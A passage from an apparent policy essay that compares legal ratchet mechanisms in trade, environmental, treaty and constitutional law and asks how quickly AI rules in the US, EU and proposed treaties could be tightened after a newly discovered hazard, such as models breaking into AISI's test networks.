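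CSIS thinks the state laws could serve as a blueprint for a federal one, and OpenAI evidently agrees. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a note for the Institute for Security and Technology (Khan, 2026), reports that in June OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would codify recent and pending state laws. But Congress can copy state laws only if the states have been free to write them. A permanent ceiling on state law would preserve what the states had learned by 2026 but prevent them from learning more by trying stricter rules.

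The arguments for uniformity are strongest for technical matters on which everyone benefits from a single answer, such as the format of an incident report or the qualifications of an auditor, and weaker for deciding which hazards should be regulated at all. If Congress also wants to bar stricter state rules on hazards, it needs a federal body that can tighten its own rules about as quickly as a state could have. The FRONTIER Act goes part of the way, but its voting thresholds make rules easier to loosen than to tighten.

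### Trade agreements that lock in each loosening

A federal ceiling stays where Congress set it, but some trade agreements contain a ratchet clause, a limit that moves only toward less restriction.

CETA, the trade agreement between Canada and the European Union, has applied provisionally since 2017. It forbids certain restrictions on foreign investors and service companies, such as treating them worse than domestic ones. Each side could keep existing restrictions that break these rules by listing them in an annex. Article 8.15 lets a government amend a listed restriction only if the amendment "does not decrease the conformity of the measure, as it existed immediately before". The amendment is compared with the restriction's latest version, so a government that relaxes a restriction cannot later undo the change. Without the phrase "as it existed immediately before", the government could return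 to the level it listed when it signed.

The trade agreement that Australia and the United States brought into force in 2005 has a clause of the same type covering Australian television. Commercial channels must fill at least 55 percent of their main broadcasting hours with Australian programs. If a government cut the quota to 40 percent and local production collapsed, a later government could return to 55 percent only by getting American consent or by breaching the agreement and accepting retaliation. Australia has kept the quota at 55 percent. The clause gives a government good reason not to try a lower quota for a few years, because it might not be able to restore the old one.

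Foreign investors value this certainty, and for many restrictions the clause does little harm. It wouldn't stop Canada from requiring safety tests for every AI model, since an even-handed test doesn't discriminate against foreigners. It could matter if a government relaxed a limit on foreign ownership of data centers, or a rule that only domestic companies may run AI in power grids, and then regretted it. CETA lets governments stay free to tighten restrictions in whole sectors by listing them in a second annex, which has no ratchet, but they had to name those sectors in advance, and negotiations ended in 2014.

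## Rules that are easier to tighten than to loosen

CETA's ratchet clause stops a government from restoring a restriction after relaxing it. Several older laws do the reverse with a tightening ratchet, which stops a regulator from relaxing a restriction after tightening it. California's Oldham measure, which would have sent weakening amendments to the voters, also had a tightening ratchet.

A drafter can build a tightening ratchet by making loosening harder or by making tightening easier, but only making tightening easier speeds up the response to a new danger. If the seven-member commission needs five votes to loosen a rule and four to tighten it, a warning that persuades four members tightens the rule as fast as it would if both took four votes. The five-vote requirement matters later, when the history effect can keep the rule strict even if the warning proves false. Most well-known examples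 only make loosening harder.

### Water permits

In the United States, a factory or sewage plant needs a permit to discharge waste into a river. The permit limits particular pollutants and lasts up to five years. In 1987 Congress added an anti-backsliding provision to the Clean Water Act, which restricts an agency's power to renew a permit with looser limits. Elder's memo to EPA officials, *Interim Guidance on Implementation of Section 402(o) Anti-backsliding Rules*, describes the requests that the provision covers. A company may want to replace a limit that an official wrote for its plant alone with a looser national standard that came later, or to loosen a limit based on a state's standards.

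EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010) lists the provision's exceptions. An agency may relax a limit, depending on its type, if the plant has changed substantially, if officials made a technical mistake, if new information has come in, or if the company installed the required equipment, ran it properly and still couldn't comply. No exception allows a limit that would make the river violate its quality standards.

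In one of the manual's examples, a factory is allowed to release 60 milligrams of suspended solids per liter but releases 100, and it asks for a limit of 100. The river is too dirty to meet its standard, but new modeling shows that it would if the factory kept to 75. The agency may raise the limit to 75 but no higher. In another example, a state relaxes its standard for fecal bacteria, and a sewage plant that has been exceeding its old limit asks for one based on the new standard. The agency must refuse, partly because the statute does not count a revised regulation as new information.

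This sensibly separates new evidence from a change of mind. A company that wants a looser limit has to point to new facts about the river or the plant, and a new governor with different views is not enough. The exceptions also work in practice. In *Rio Hondo Land v. EPA* (2021), a federal appeals court upheld a permit that relied on one of them, because EPA had based the permit on a recent study of how much pollution the river could take.

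None of this makes it quicker to tighten a permit. An agency that learns of a new danger goes through the same steps as before, and a company that expects a limit to be permanent has more reason to fight it. The provision also does nothing where no limit exists. For decades factories released PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, under permits that didn't mention them.

Some permits had a catch-all condition that could have covered unlisted pollutants, because it forbade any discharge that made the river violate its standards. When Oregon's environmental agency deleted similar open-ended language from a permit, an environmental group sued and called it backsliding. The state's Court of Appeals disagreed, LexBlog reports, because the deleted language did not itself limit what came out of the pipe. The rule against backsliding therefore protected the limits on known pollutants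 but did not stop the agency from removing the condition most useful against unknown ones.

### Appliance standards and the ways around the ban

US law on the efficiency of household appliances has an even stricter ban on weakening standards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025), the Department of Energy may not change a standard in a way that lets a product use more energy. It must also revisit each standard within six years and either propose a new one or explain why the old one doesn't need to change.

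The ban has held up in court. In January 2001, just before Clinton left office, the department required new central air conditioners to be 30 percent more efficient. The Bush administration cut this to 20 percent before the rule took effect. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), a federal appeals court restored the 30 percent, holding that the ban applies as soon as the department publishes a standard, even if manufacturers still have years to comply.

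The duty to update standards has worked less well than the ban on weakening them, which did little to bring new standards sooner. In 2007 the GAO found that the department had missed all 34 of the deadlines that had come due, some by as much as 15 years. It estimated that the delays on four types of product would cost at least $28 billion in lost energy savings. The Washington Examiner's *Appeals court rejects Biden efficiency rules for appliances* quotes the Biden administration still complaining of a "vast backlog of outdated energy efficiency standards".

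The law has one faster process, which lets the department issue a standard as a final rule without proposing it first if manufacturers, states and consumer groups jointly recommend it. But the department must withdraw the rule if an adverse comment gives it a reasonable basis for doing so, as the Fifth Circuit explains in its opinion on the 2024 standards for stoves and ovens. The department had started the ordinary process for those standards before switching to the faster one. In August 2026 the court sent them back for reconsideration, according to Farah (2026), in *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances*.

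The hardest test of the ban began on May 12, 2025, when the department announced proposals to eliminate or reduce 47 regulations, many of them efficiency standards. It argued that the ban only stops it from going below the levels Congress wrote into the statute, so it could undo anything it had added itself. The Congressional Research Service thinks this conflicts with *Abraham*. It sees more support for the department's separate argument that the law gives it no power over the water used by dishwashers and washing machines. Four months after the announcement, most of the proposals were still not final.

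The administration and its allies in Congress had other options. The ban on weaker standards binds the Energy Department but not Congress, which needed only 51 senators to repeal a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Three days before the announcement, President Trump had signed four such repeals of department rules, including a stricter standard for tankless gas water heaters. The department also announced that it was withdrawing four standards and postponing three others, Utility Dive reported. Andrew deLaski, who runs a group that campaigns for appliance standards, called the withdrawal of the electric motor standard "uncharted territory". By June 2026 the administration had repealed several Biden-era appliance rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court tosses DC Circuit ruling on Biden's gas appliance rules* (2026).

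The department can also stop defending a standard in court. In 2023 it adopted a furnace standard that only condensing gas models can meet. According to Utility Dive, these burn less gas but usually can't vent through an ordinary chimney, so some homeowners would need expensive alterations. Critics sued, citing a legal ban on standards that would drive a useful product feature off the market. Farah (2025) reported in *DC Circuit backs DOE efficiency rules for furnaces, water heaters* that a federal appeals court upheld the standard, deciding by two votes to one that venting was not such a feature.

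The following April, the government told the Supreme Court that it now considered the rule legally mistaken (Farah 2026, *Supreme Court revives gas industry fight over Biden efficiency regs*). On June 8, 2026, the justices threw out the lower court's ruling and told it to reconsider in light of the government's new position. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the order as "modest in form but consequential in substance". If the lower court now rules against the furnace standard, the department will be rid of the standard without having weakened it itself.

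Enforcement is also optional in practice. Beveridge & Diamond's *Does Energy Star Takeover and Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift* (2026) found little public evidence that the department had enforced its standards in the 14 months before it sued the air conditioner maker Friedrich in March 2026.

Then in July, the Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) announced a proposal to change how the department sets standards. The proposal would revive a 2020 rule from the first Trump administration, according to Tamborrino (2026) in *DOE proposes updates to process rule for energy efficiency standards*. That rule blocked a stricter standard unless it would save a large amount of energy nationwide or cut the product's energy use by at least 10 percent. A consumer advocate quoted by Walton (2026) in *DOE wants to 'permanently end'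 appliance efficiency requirements* called the proposal an "obstacle course of restrictions". If the law still bans loosening and the department makes tightening very hard, the standards will stay where they are.

Manufacturers liked the promise of a more predictable process but didn't want the changes to "apply retroactively to standards already finalized", according to Walton (2026), *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes*. Companies that have already paid to redesign their products may gain little from letting competitors sell the old designs.

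### The Montreal Protocol

The treaty that protects the ozone layer is the clearest case of a procedure that sped up tightening. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1985, scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. The cause was still in dispute when governments signed the treaty on September 16, 1987.

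The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) first froze each developed country's CFC use at its 1986 level, then required a cut to 80 percent from mid-1993 and to 50 percent from mid-1998. The last cut would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise.

The treaty also allows quick changes, called adjustments, to the limits on substances already on its lists. Under the current text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the parties must first try to reach consensus. As a last resort, two-thirds of those voting can decide, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.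 Until the double majority was introduced in 1990, the two-thirds had to represent at least half of total consumption, according to the amendment text published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, which favored the biggest users.

Controls on a substance that is not on the lists require an amendment. An amendment binds only the governments that ratify it at home, as the 1997 amendment in the International Environmental Agreements Database illustrates.

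By early 1988, aircraft measurements had tied the Antarctic hole to chlorine from CFCs, and a panel of more than 100 scientists had reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000. In 1991 scientists found losses in spring and summer as well, when people spend more time outdoors. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties moved the end date to 1996.

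| Year | CFC limit under the 1987 text | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80% | 80% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are shares of 1986 consumption and apply to developed countries. Developing countries had about ten more years to comply. The rule for halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, began as a freeze at the 1986 level, then became a phase-out by 2000, and later a phase-out by 1994.

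Both meetings also adopted amendments, and the comparison is fairly clean because the same governments were responding to the same science. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) took effect on March 7, 1991, a little over eight months after the London meeting. The London amendment, which added substances such as the solvent methyl chloroform, took more than two years to take effect. The Copenhagen adjustments, which the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* describes as binding on all parties, took ten months, and the Copenhagen amendment took almost 19. Individual countries can take much longer to ratify an amendment. In 2016 the parties agreed to add HFCs, refrigerants that warm the climate, and the United States ratified that amendment six years later.

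It also helped that chemical companies were developing substitutes and that a fund paid poorer countries to switch. The parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus, so nobody can say how many would have passed on a contested vote. Still, a government that knows it can be outvoted has less to gain from holding out.

Two-thirds of the parties could use the adjustment procedure to raise a limit as easily as to lower one, but they have used it overwhelmingly to tighten limits. In 1995, for example, the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered one figure in the cap on HCFCs, a milder substitute for CFCs, from 3.1 to 2.8 percent. Any country may also adopt stricter limits on its own. The ozone layer is healing and should recover by around the middle of the century, according to the *Vienna Convention Handbook* (2018).

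Governments could respond to a newly discovered hazard within a year if it came from a listed substance, meaning one they had already agreed to control. For unlisted substances, they had to wait for ratification, which accounted for most of the delay.

### Whaling, and three-quarters in both directions

The International Whaling Commission requires three-quarters of the votes cast for any decision that binds its members, including any change to its catch rules. In 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits to zero. The moratorium took effect in 1986, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024).

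Opponents of the moratorium need the same three-quarters to lift it and have never come close. In 2006 they won a vote, 33 to 32, for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary, but it stayed in force. They tried again in Hobart, Australia, in the fall of 2026, with a draft resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that could have opened the way to commercial whaling. Its supporters abandoned it on the last day (Kessler, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

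But the threshold has also blocked new protections. The commission has considered a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic at almost every meeting since 1999, according to The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling*. In 2024 the vote was 40 to 14 in favor, or 74 percent, with three abstentions. Two more votes in favor would have been enough. In Hobart the sanctuary fell four votes short, and two of its supporters, Finland and Luxembourg, had not sent anyone, according to taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026).

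Like the Senate's 60-vote threshold, the three-quarters requirement protects whichever rule is already in force. If two of the 25 governments that voted for the whaling ban in 1982 had voted against it, the moratorium would have failed with 72 percent of the vote, and the requirement would have protected whalers instead of whales. Conservationists like the requirement when it protects the moratorium and complain when the same clause blocks the sanctuary.

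Members can also escape the rules. The whaling convention lets a government opt out of a new rule by objecting in time, which Norway did. Iceland rejoined in 2002 with a reservation, and Japan left the commission in 2019. Stanway reports in *South Atlantic whale sanctuary plan blocked at international meeting* that the three countries together caught 825 whales in a year. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can't opt out of an adjustment, although they can leave the treaty.

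### Rights that Congress may enlarge but not dilute

Constitutional law also has a ratchet, which comes from a 1966 case about voting. New York let people vote only if they could read and write English. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 overrode this for anyone who had finished sixth grade in a Puerto Rican school that taught in another language. The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees everyone equal protection of the laws and gives Congress the power to "enforce" that guarantee. New York argued that Congress could override a state law only if the courts found that it violated the amendment.

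The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument 7–2 in *Katzenbach v. Morgan* (1966). The majority said it was enough that Congress could reasonably have seen the English test as discrimination. According to EBSCO's *Katzenbach v. Morgan*, Justice John Marshall Harlan warned in dissent that if Congress could expand rights beyond what the courts recognized, it could logically shrink them too. Justice William Brennan replied in a footnote that Congress has "no power to restrict, abrogate, or dilute these guarantees". On this theory, Congress can add to the rights the courts recognize but not reduce them.

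The *Morgan* ratchet made responses to discrimination faster because Congress could act on evidence of it in many places at once, while people who relied on the courts had to challenge one practice at a time.

The Court narrowed the theory in 1997. Seven years earlier it had relaxed its test for general laws that burden religious practice, and Congress had responded with a statute meant to restore strict scrutiny. The statute also added a least-restrictive-means test, which the Court's earlier decisions on religion had not used. An archbishop relied on the statute after the city of Boerne, Texas, refused a permit to enlarge a church. In *City of Boerne v. Flores*, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the statute as it applied to states and cities, and counted the added test as a sign that it went too far. "Congress does not enforce a constitutional right by changing what the right is," the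 Court wrote. A law passed under this power must now have "congruence and proportionality" between the violations it addresses and the remedy. Schmidt says in *Section 5's Forgotten Years* that the Court rejected the heart of *Morgan*. Congress can still go somewhat beyond what the courts require, but it first needs a record of violations, which is hard to assemble for a new problem.

*Boerne* also shows how hard it can be to say whether a change tightens or loosens a rule, since a stronger right for the church meant a weaker building rule for the city. The same difficulty arose in 2026 over the Voting Rights Act. Congress had strengthened the act in 1982 in response to a Supreme Court decision that read it narrowly, as Just Security's *Callais Kills Voting Rights Act* recounts. Louisiana later drew a second majority-Black congressional district to comply. On April 29, 2026, the Court held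 that the act did not require the district and that drawing it was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026). One side saw the district as expanding some voters' rights, while the Court saw it as violating equal protection.

### Mistakes that are hard to undo

The main objection to a tightening ratchet is that some strict rules are wrong, or become wrong, and the ratchet keeps them anyway. Dishwasher standards are an example. In 2018 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, told the Energy Department that the average cycle had grown from about 70 minutes in 1983 to about 140, and blamed the efficiency standards. The department couldn't relax the standard for all dishwashers, so in 2020 it created a separate class, with no energy or water limits, for machines that finish in an hour or less.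 The Biden administration abolished the class in 2022, and in January 2024 the Fifth Circuit threw out that decision.

The judges found evidence in the department's own record that the standards might be making people use more energy and water, according to Fox News' *Democrats had a busy year declaring war on appliances*. People unhappy with a slow or weak machine may run it twice or wash the dishes by hand. The court reviewed the department's reasoning and did not measure anything, so there is stronger evidence for longer cycles than for wasted water. Six years after the complaint, the department still had not settled on an answer to it.

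Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can't Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) defends the ban by arguing that manufacturers work harder to find cheap ways to comply if they can't lobby for a weaker standard. It adds that appliance standards have become easier to meet over time. That is a good argument for keeping a standard that was roughly right to begin with, but not for keeping one that targets the wrong thing.

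The better reply is that a ratchet can have exceptions that don't require reopening the whole rule. The Clean Water Act's exceptions let an agency correct a limit when the facts about a plant or river change, and someone with a direct interest in the correction can bring the evidence. The Montreal Protocol lets the parties permit uses they agree are essential, so companies could keep making CFC inhalers for people with asthma after 1996, until substitutes were ready.

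Review dates have a poorer record. When the whaling commission adopted its moratorium, it promised to assess the effects by 1990 and consider new catch limits. Its scientists devised a cautious method for calculating how many whales a population could lose, which the commission accepted in 1994 but has never used to set a commercial catch limit. Many members oppose whaling on principle and would have voted no whatever the scientists found. But even if most members had been persuaded, setting new limits would have required three-quarters of the votes.

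## Acting on a newly discovered AI hazard

The whaling commission gave itself eight years to review its moratorium, but AI hazards can grow much faster than that. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete The Last Ones, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the hardest of these networks in every completed run.

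Zero Energy has stronger defenses than The Last Ones. Security reviewers had checked its design, and the testers planted no way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra still found a way in on all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

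The test left out some of what protects a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had planned. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed in every attempt, so the test was not trivial.

AISI is a research organization and can't bind developers. The National Cyber Security Centre only advised organizations to reassess their resilience. A government that wanted binding limits on such models would have had the evidence by December, but would still have had to do most of the work of adopting them.

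### From a finding to a binding rule

A newly discovered hazard has to pass through six steps before a rule covers it, and each design in the earlier sections slows different steps.

| Step | What has to happen | What can slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone finds the hazard and tells the regulator | Narrow reporting duties, or testing rules that have expired |
| Agreement | Decision-makers accept that it is real and serious | A law that demands strong proof before any action |
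| Proposal | Someone with authority drafts a stricter rule | Limits on what a regulator may propose, a federal ceiling on state law, or a chair who won't schedule a vote |
| Vote | Enough members approve | A supermajority for tightening, or a veto |
| Court challenge | The rule survives a lawsuit | A test that only restrictions must pass, as in right-to-compute laws |
| Entry into force | Developers have to comply | Comment periods, ratification and grace periods |

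Even without unusual obstacles, a US rule could take about ten months. Suppose an agency had begun work on the day of AISI's April finding. If it took three months to draft a rule, two to collect comments and three to finish, and then waited the 60 days that apply to rules with large economic effects, the rule would bind developers in February 2027. The rule would rest on evidence about a small, weakly defended network, and models would have beaten the hardest network two months before the rule took effect. Those durations are optimistic. EPA spent ten years on its asbestos ban and then lost in court.

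An unequal voting threshold affects only one of the six steps, but unlike a comment period, which adds a known number of weeks, a missing vote stops the process until someone changes their mind or leaves.

### How many members the evidence persuades

Suppose a hazard is real, and each of the commission's seven members has a 60 percent chance of finding the evidence convincing, independently of the others. There are 35 ways to choose four members from seven, so the chance that exactly four are convinced is 35 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4³, or about 29 percent. Adding the chances for five, six and seven gives 71 percent for at least four. The table also gives results for stronger evidence and for members whose opinions are linked.

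| How members respond to the evidence | At least four votes | At least five | At least six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each convinced with probability 0.6, independently | 71% | 42% | 16% |
| Each convinced with probability 0.8, independently | 97% | 85% | 58% |
| Probability 0.6, but all seven always agree | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Probability 0.6; all agree half the time, independent otherwise | 66% | 51% | 38% |
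| Two members never convinced, the other five at 0.6 | 34% | 8% | 0% |

If evidence has a 60 percent chance of convincing each member, requiring five votes instead of four cuts the chance of action by 29 percentage points. If the evidence has an 80 percent chance of convincing each member, the cut is only 12 points. The extra vote therefore reduces the chance of action most in the first months, when one laboratory has a result and another can't reproduce it. It also gives members who want to act a reason to wait, since better evidence would raise their chance of getting five votes from 42 to 85 percent.

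A higher threshold can cause a long delay. If the commission votes every three months and members decide afresh each time, the average wait after the first vote is about one month when four votes are needed, four months when five are needed and 16 months when six are needed. In practice, a member who votes no in March will probably vote no again in June, so the wait could be longer.

Opinions are rarely independent, because members read the same reports and talk to each other. If all seven always agreed, the chance of approval would be 60 percent whether the rule required one vote or seven. Partial agreement narrows the gap between requiring four votes and requiring five.

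Agreement within opposing camps lowers the chance of action. If two members will never support a new restriction, perhaps because the president who appointed them opposes all AI rules, every other member must vote yes to reach five votes, and the chance of action falls to 8 percent. A third such member would reduce it to zero. Whoever sets a threshold should consider how members are chosen, because shared evidence pushes a commission toward the middle rows of the table, while party appointments push it toward the last row.

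### What the European Commission can change without a new law

The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, update some details of the law through delegated acts, which don't require the full legislative process.

One such part is a list of high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of systems on the list have duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. *Article 7* of the act lets the Commission add a use if it falls within one of eight areas that the act names, including employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and if its risk at least equals that of the uses already listed. The Commission may remove a use if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

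A use with a middling risk can be too dangerous to remove from the list but not dangerous enough to add, so it stays on or off the list as the original drafters left it. This is a small gridlock interval created by legal tests instead of votes. It doesn't clearly favor strict or lax rules.

The limit to eight areas is a bigger obstacle to acting on a new hazard. A general-purpose model that can break into a well-defended network doesn't fall under areas such as education or law enforcement, and the Commission can't add an area by itself. Article 112 of the act (European Commission online edition) requires the Commission to report on the need for new areas by August 2028 and every four years after that. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, would then have to pass a law to add one.

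The act handles general-purpose models separately. *Article 51*, in the same European Commission edition, presumes that a model has dangerous capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Commission must change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date, and can raise or lower it. The American bill would let an official raise its threshold but not lower it.

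The Commission can also place a single model under these duties, however much compute its training used, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Parliament and the Council cannot block such a decision, so this is probably the fastest way to tighten any part of the act. But it only applies existing duties to one more model, so it won't help if those duties don't cover the hazard.

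*Article 97*, also in the Commission's edition, sets out how Parliament and the Council can object to a delegated act. The Commission first consults experts from every member state. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the act takes effect. An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament (361 of 720) or a large majority of governments in the Council. Opponents of an update must therefore gather the votes, whether it tightens or loosens the rules.

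The power runs in five-year periods that renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. Under an ordinary sunset clause, it would lapse unless supporters won a vote to renew it. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, but acts already in force stay in force.

If the Commission needed three months to draft an act and consult the experts, the act would take effect six to nine months after the Commission started. For AISI's April finding, that would be between October 2026 and January 2027, slightly sooner than for the hypothetical US agency.

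The legal power to update the rules has not yet led to quick updates. The act requires the Commission to review the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year. The first review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), came almost 22 months after the act took effect. The Commission had consulted the member states in May and June 2025, and most of those present saw no need to change the list of bans because they had little experience with it. One government suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission replied that other EU laws seemed to cover the risk sufficiently and marked the idea for further monitoring.

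The governments' caution was reasonable because the rules on high-risk systems did not yet apply. But such caution means a yearly review can pass over a hazard because the regulator has no record of enforcing the rules that might have caught it.

### The Digital Omnibus

Only a new law can change the AI Act's list of banned practices, and the EU has passed one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which officials call the Digital Omnibus on AI, both loosened and tightened the Act.

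It loosened the rules by postponing the duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As a result of the delay, adding a use to the high-risk list now would impose no duties before December 2027. Lawmakers also softened companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and now require only measures to support that understanding.

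The law tightened the rules by banning "nudification" apps, which make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built to produce such material and systems that foreseeably produce it because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. It began to apply on December 2, 2026.

| Stage | AI Act | Digital Omnibus |
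|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the law | April 21, 2021 | November 19, 2025 |
| Parliament and Council adopt it | June 13, 2024 | July 8, 2026 |
| It enters into force | August 1, 2024 | July 27, 2026 |
| Time from proposal to adoption | 1,149 days | 231 days |

The amendment took about a fifth as long as the original. Changing a few articles is easier than writing a whole law, but a deadline also sped up the process. The postponed duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, so companies and governments that wanted the delay needed the amendment to become law before then. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position only on June 16, and the amendment took effect six days before the deadline.

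The ban benefited from a bill that was already moving. In January 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, caused an international scandal because users were making it undress women in photographs. The Commission's November proposal had not included a ban, and lawmakers added one during the negotiations. A side that wanted looser rules by a fixed date therefore helped to pass a stricter rule. The voting model leaves out this kind of package deal.

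The response will not be equally fast for every hazard. What nudification apps do was clear without laboratory tests, few people defend them, and they had existed for years. Even so, the ban took effect 11 months after the scandal, longer than models took to get from AISI's small test network to its hardest.

### Changing the state laws

California's SB 53 doesn't let anyone widen its coverage by regulation, so any change that comes out of the state's yearly reviews will need a bill. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that the governor signed in December 2025, created an office in the Department of Financial Services that reports on the largest developers and can write regulations to carry out the act. Regulations can make a reporting duty more precise as regulators learn more, but they can't extend the act to models or companies that the statute leaves out. Illinois lawmakers can amend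 SB 315 with an ordinary bill.

An ordinary bill needs only a simple majority, but two of the three states require a larger one for a bill to take effect quickly. A California bill normally takes effect on January 1 of the following year, but it can take effect immediately if two-thirds of each house passes it as an urgency measure. OpenAI's merged chatbot measure would have required the same two-thirds for every amendment, no matter when it took effect. In Illinois, a bill passed after May 31 can't take effect before June 1 of the next year unless three-fifths of each house (36 senators and 71 representatives) agree.

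If researchers discovered a hazard in June 2027 and a simple majority in each state's legislature wanted to respond, California's rule would take effect in January 2028 and Illinois's in June 2028. Bills that loosen rules face the same delays, but waiting usually does little harm when a legislature is removing an unnecessary rule.

### Chips whose rules expire

The special chips that Aarne and Petrie imagine would shorten the last step the most, because a new rule would arrive as a software update. If each version of the rules expires after three months, no chip can run the old rules for more than three months after the new ones come out. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions last about one month, so that engineers can fix mistakes quickly, and that the periods become shorter again later if AI starts to develop too fast for the rules to keep up.

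The earlier steps would be slower because every approving power has to sign. If three powers each have an independent 60 percent chance of accepting the evidence, the chance that all three accept it is 22 percent. With five powers, it is 8 percent. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that adding signers tends to make the rules both laxer and slower to change.

Expiry also lets one power shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie worry especially about a power that has secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips and would gain from disabling everyone else's. Letting a single signer extend the current version would prevent such a shutdown, but a government could then cheat by publicly agreeing to a stricter update and quietly signing an extension of the old rules for a few of its own data centers.

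Proposed safeguards include requiring a majority to extend, having chips report which version they run, and numbering signatures so that nobody can sign two conflicting versions. If there are only three signers, however, a majority requirement means any two could extort concessions from the third.

Another answer is for a chip to fall back at expiry to a strict basic set of rules that still allows small computations, instead of locking down. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, since no later rule could forbid those computations. The fallback would also make a failed negotiation bearable for ordinary users while frontier research stopped. They expect it to be very hard to build into early versions.

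For most situations, Aarne and Petrie reject chips whose rules can only become more permissive, because regulators could not add restrictions later. Chip owners could also refuse to fix original software that fails to block something it was meant to block, since the flaw gives them more freedom. And regulators could never add an enforcement method that nobody had thought of at the start.

The design could suit very strict initial rules, adopted after a major accident, that ban every large computation officials have not approved. On the first day, almost all the world's computing hardware would still lack these limits. Aarne and Petrie imagine the new chips going first to data centers that run approved models for users, while governments pause frontier research. Research would then move onto the chips as officials approve more kinds of work. A newly discovered hazard is less of a problem under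 these rules, because a dangerous type of large computation is forbidden until someone approves it. But officials can't withdraw an approval if that type of computation later turns out to be dangerous.

### A treaty that separates details from purposes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty with two ways to change it. Under Article XIV, the treaty's technical staff may change specific definitions and implementation methods if a majority of its executive council agrees. Changes to the purposes of the articles or to the voting procedures require an amendment. One-third of the member states must support considering an amendment, and a single state can then defeat it.

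If better algorithms made a definition too lax, a council majority could presumably correct it without each government ratifying the change. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments save time in the same way. The council could loosen a definition by the same majority, so the draft favors neither tightening nor loosening in technical changes. Because the treaty starts strict, the unanimity requirement for amendments protects its strict rules.

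Amendments that the council recommends can take a shortcut and pass if no state rejects them within 90 days, so governments that do nothing count as agreeing. This resembles the EU's procedure for delegated acts, except that here a single objection blocks the amendment. If 100 states joined and each had an independent 1 percent chance of objecting, an amendment would pass this way only about 37 percent of the time.

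Someone would have to decide whether a change affects a method or a purpose. Lowering a limit on computing power looks like a change of method. Extending the treaty to a kind of AI research that needs little computing power looks more like a new purpose, and an unexpected hazard is more likely to require that sort of change.

### Emergency revisions

Oldham's California measure has the most detailed emergency procedure among these proposals. Four of the seven commissioners could open an emergency review of the threshold that decides which AI systems the law covers. The governor could also request a review, and any AI system could trigger one by demonstrating a capability that poses a clear and immediate risk of catastrophe. The new threshold would be binding as soon as the commission published it. Public comment would follow within 30 days, and the threshold would expire after 180 days unless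 the commission confirmed it through ordinary rulemaking.

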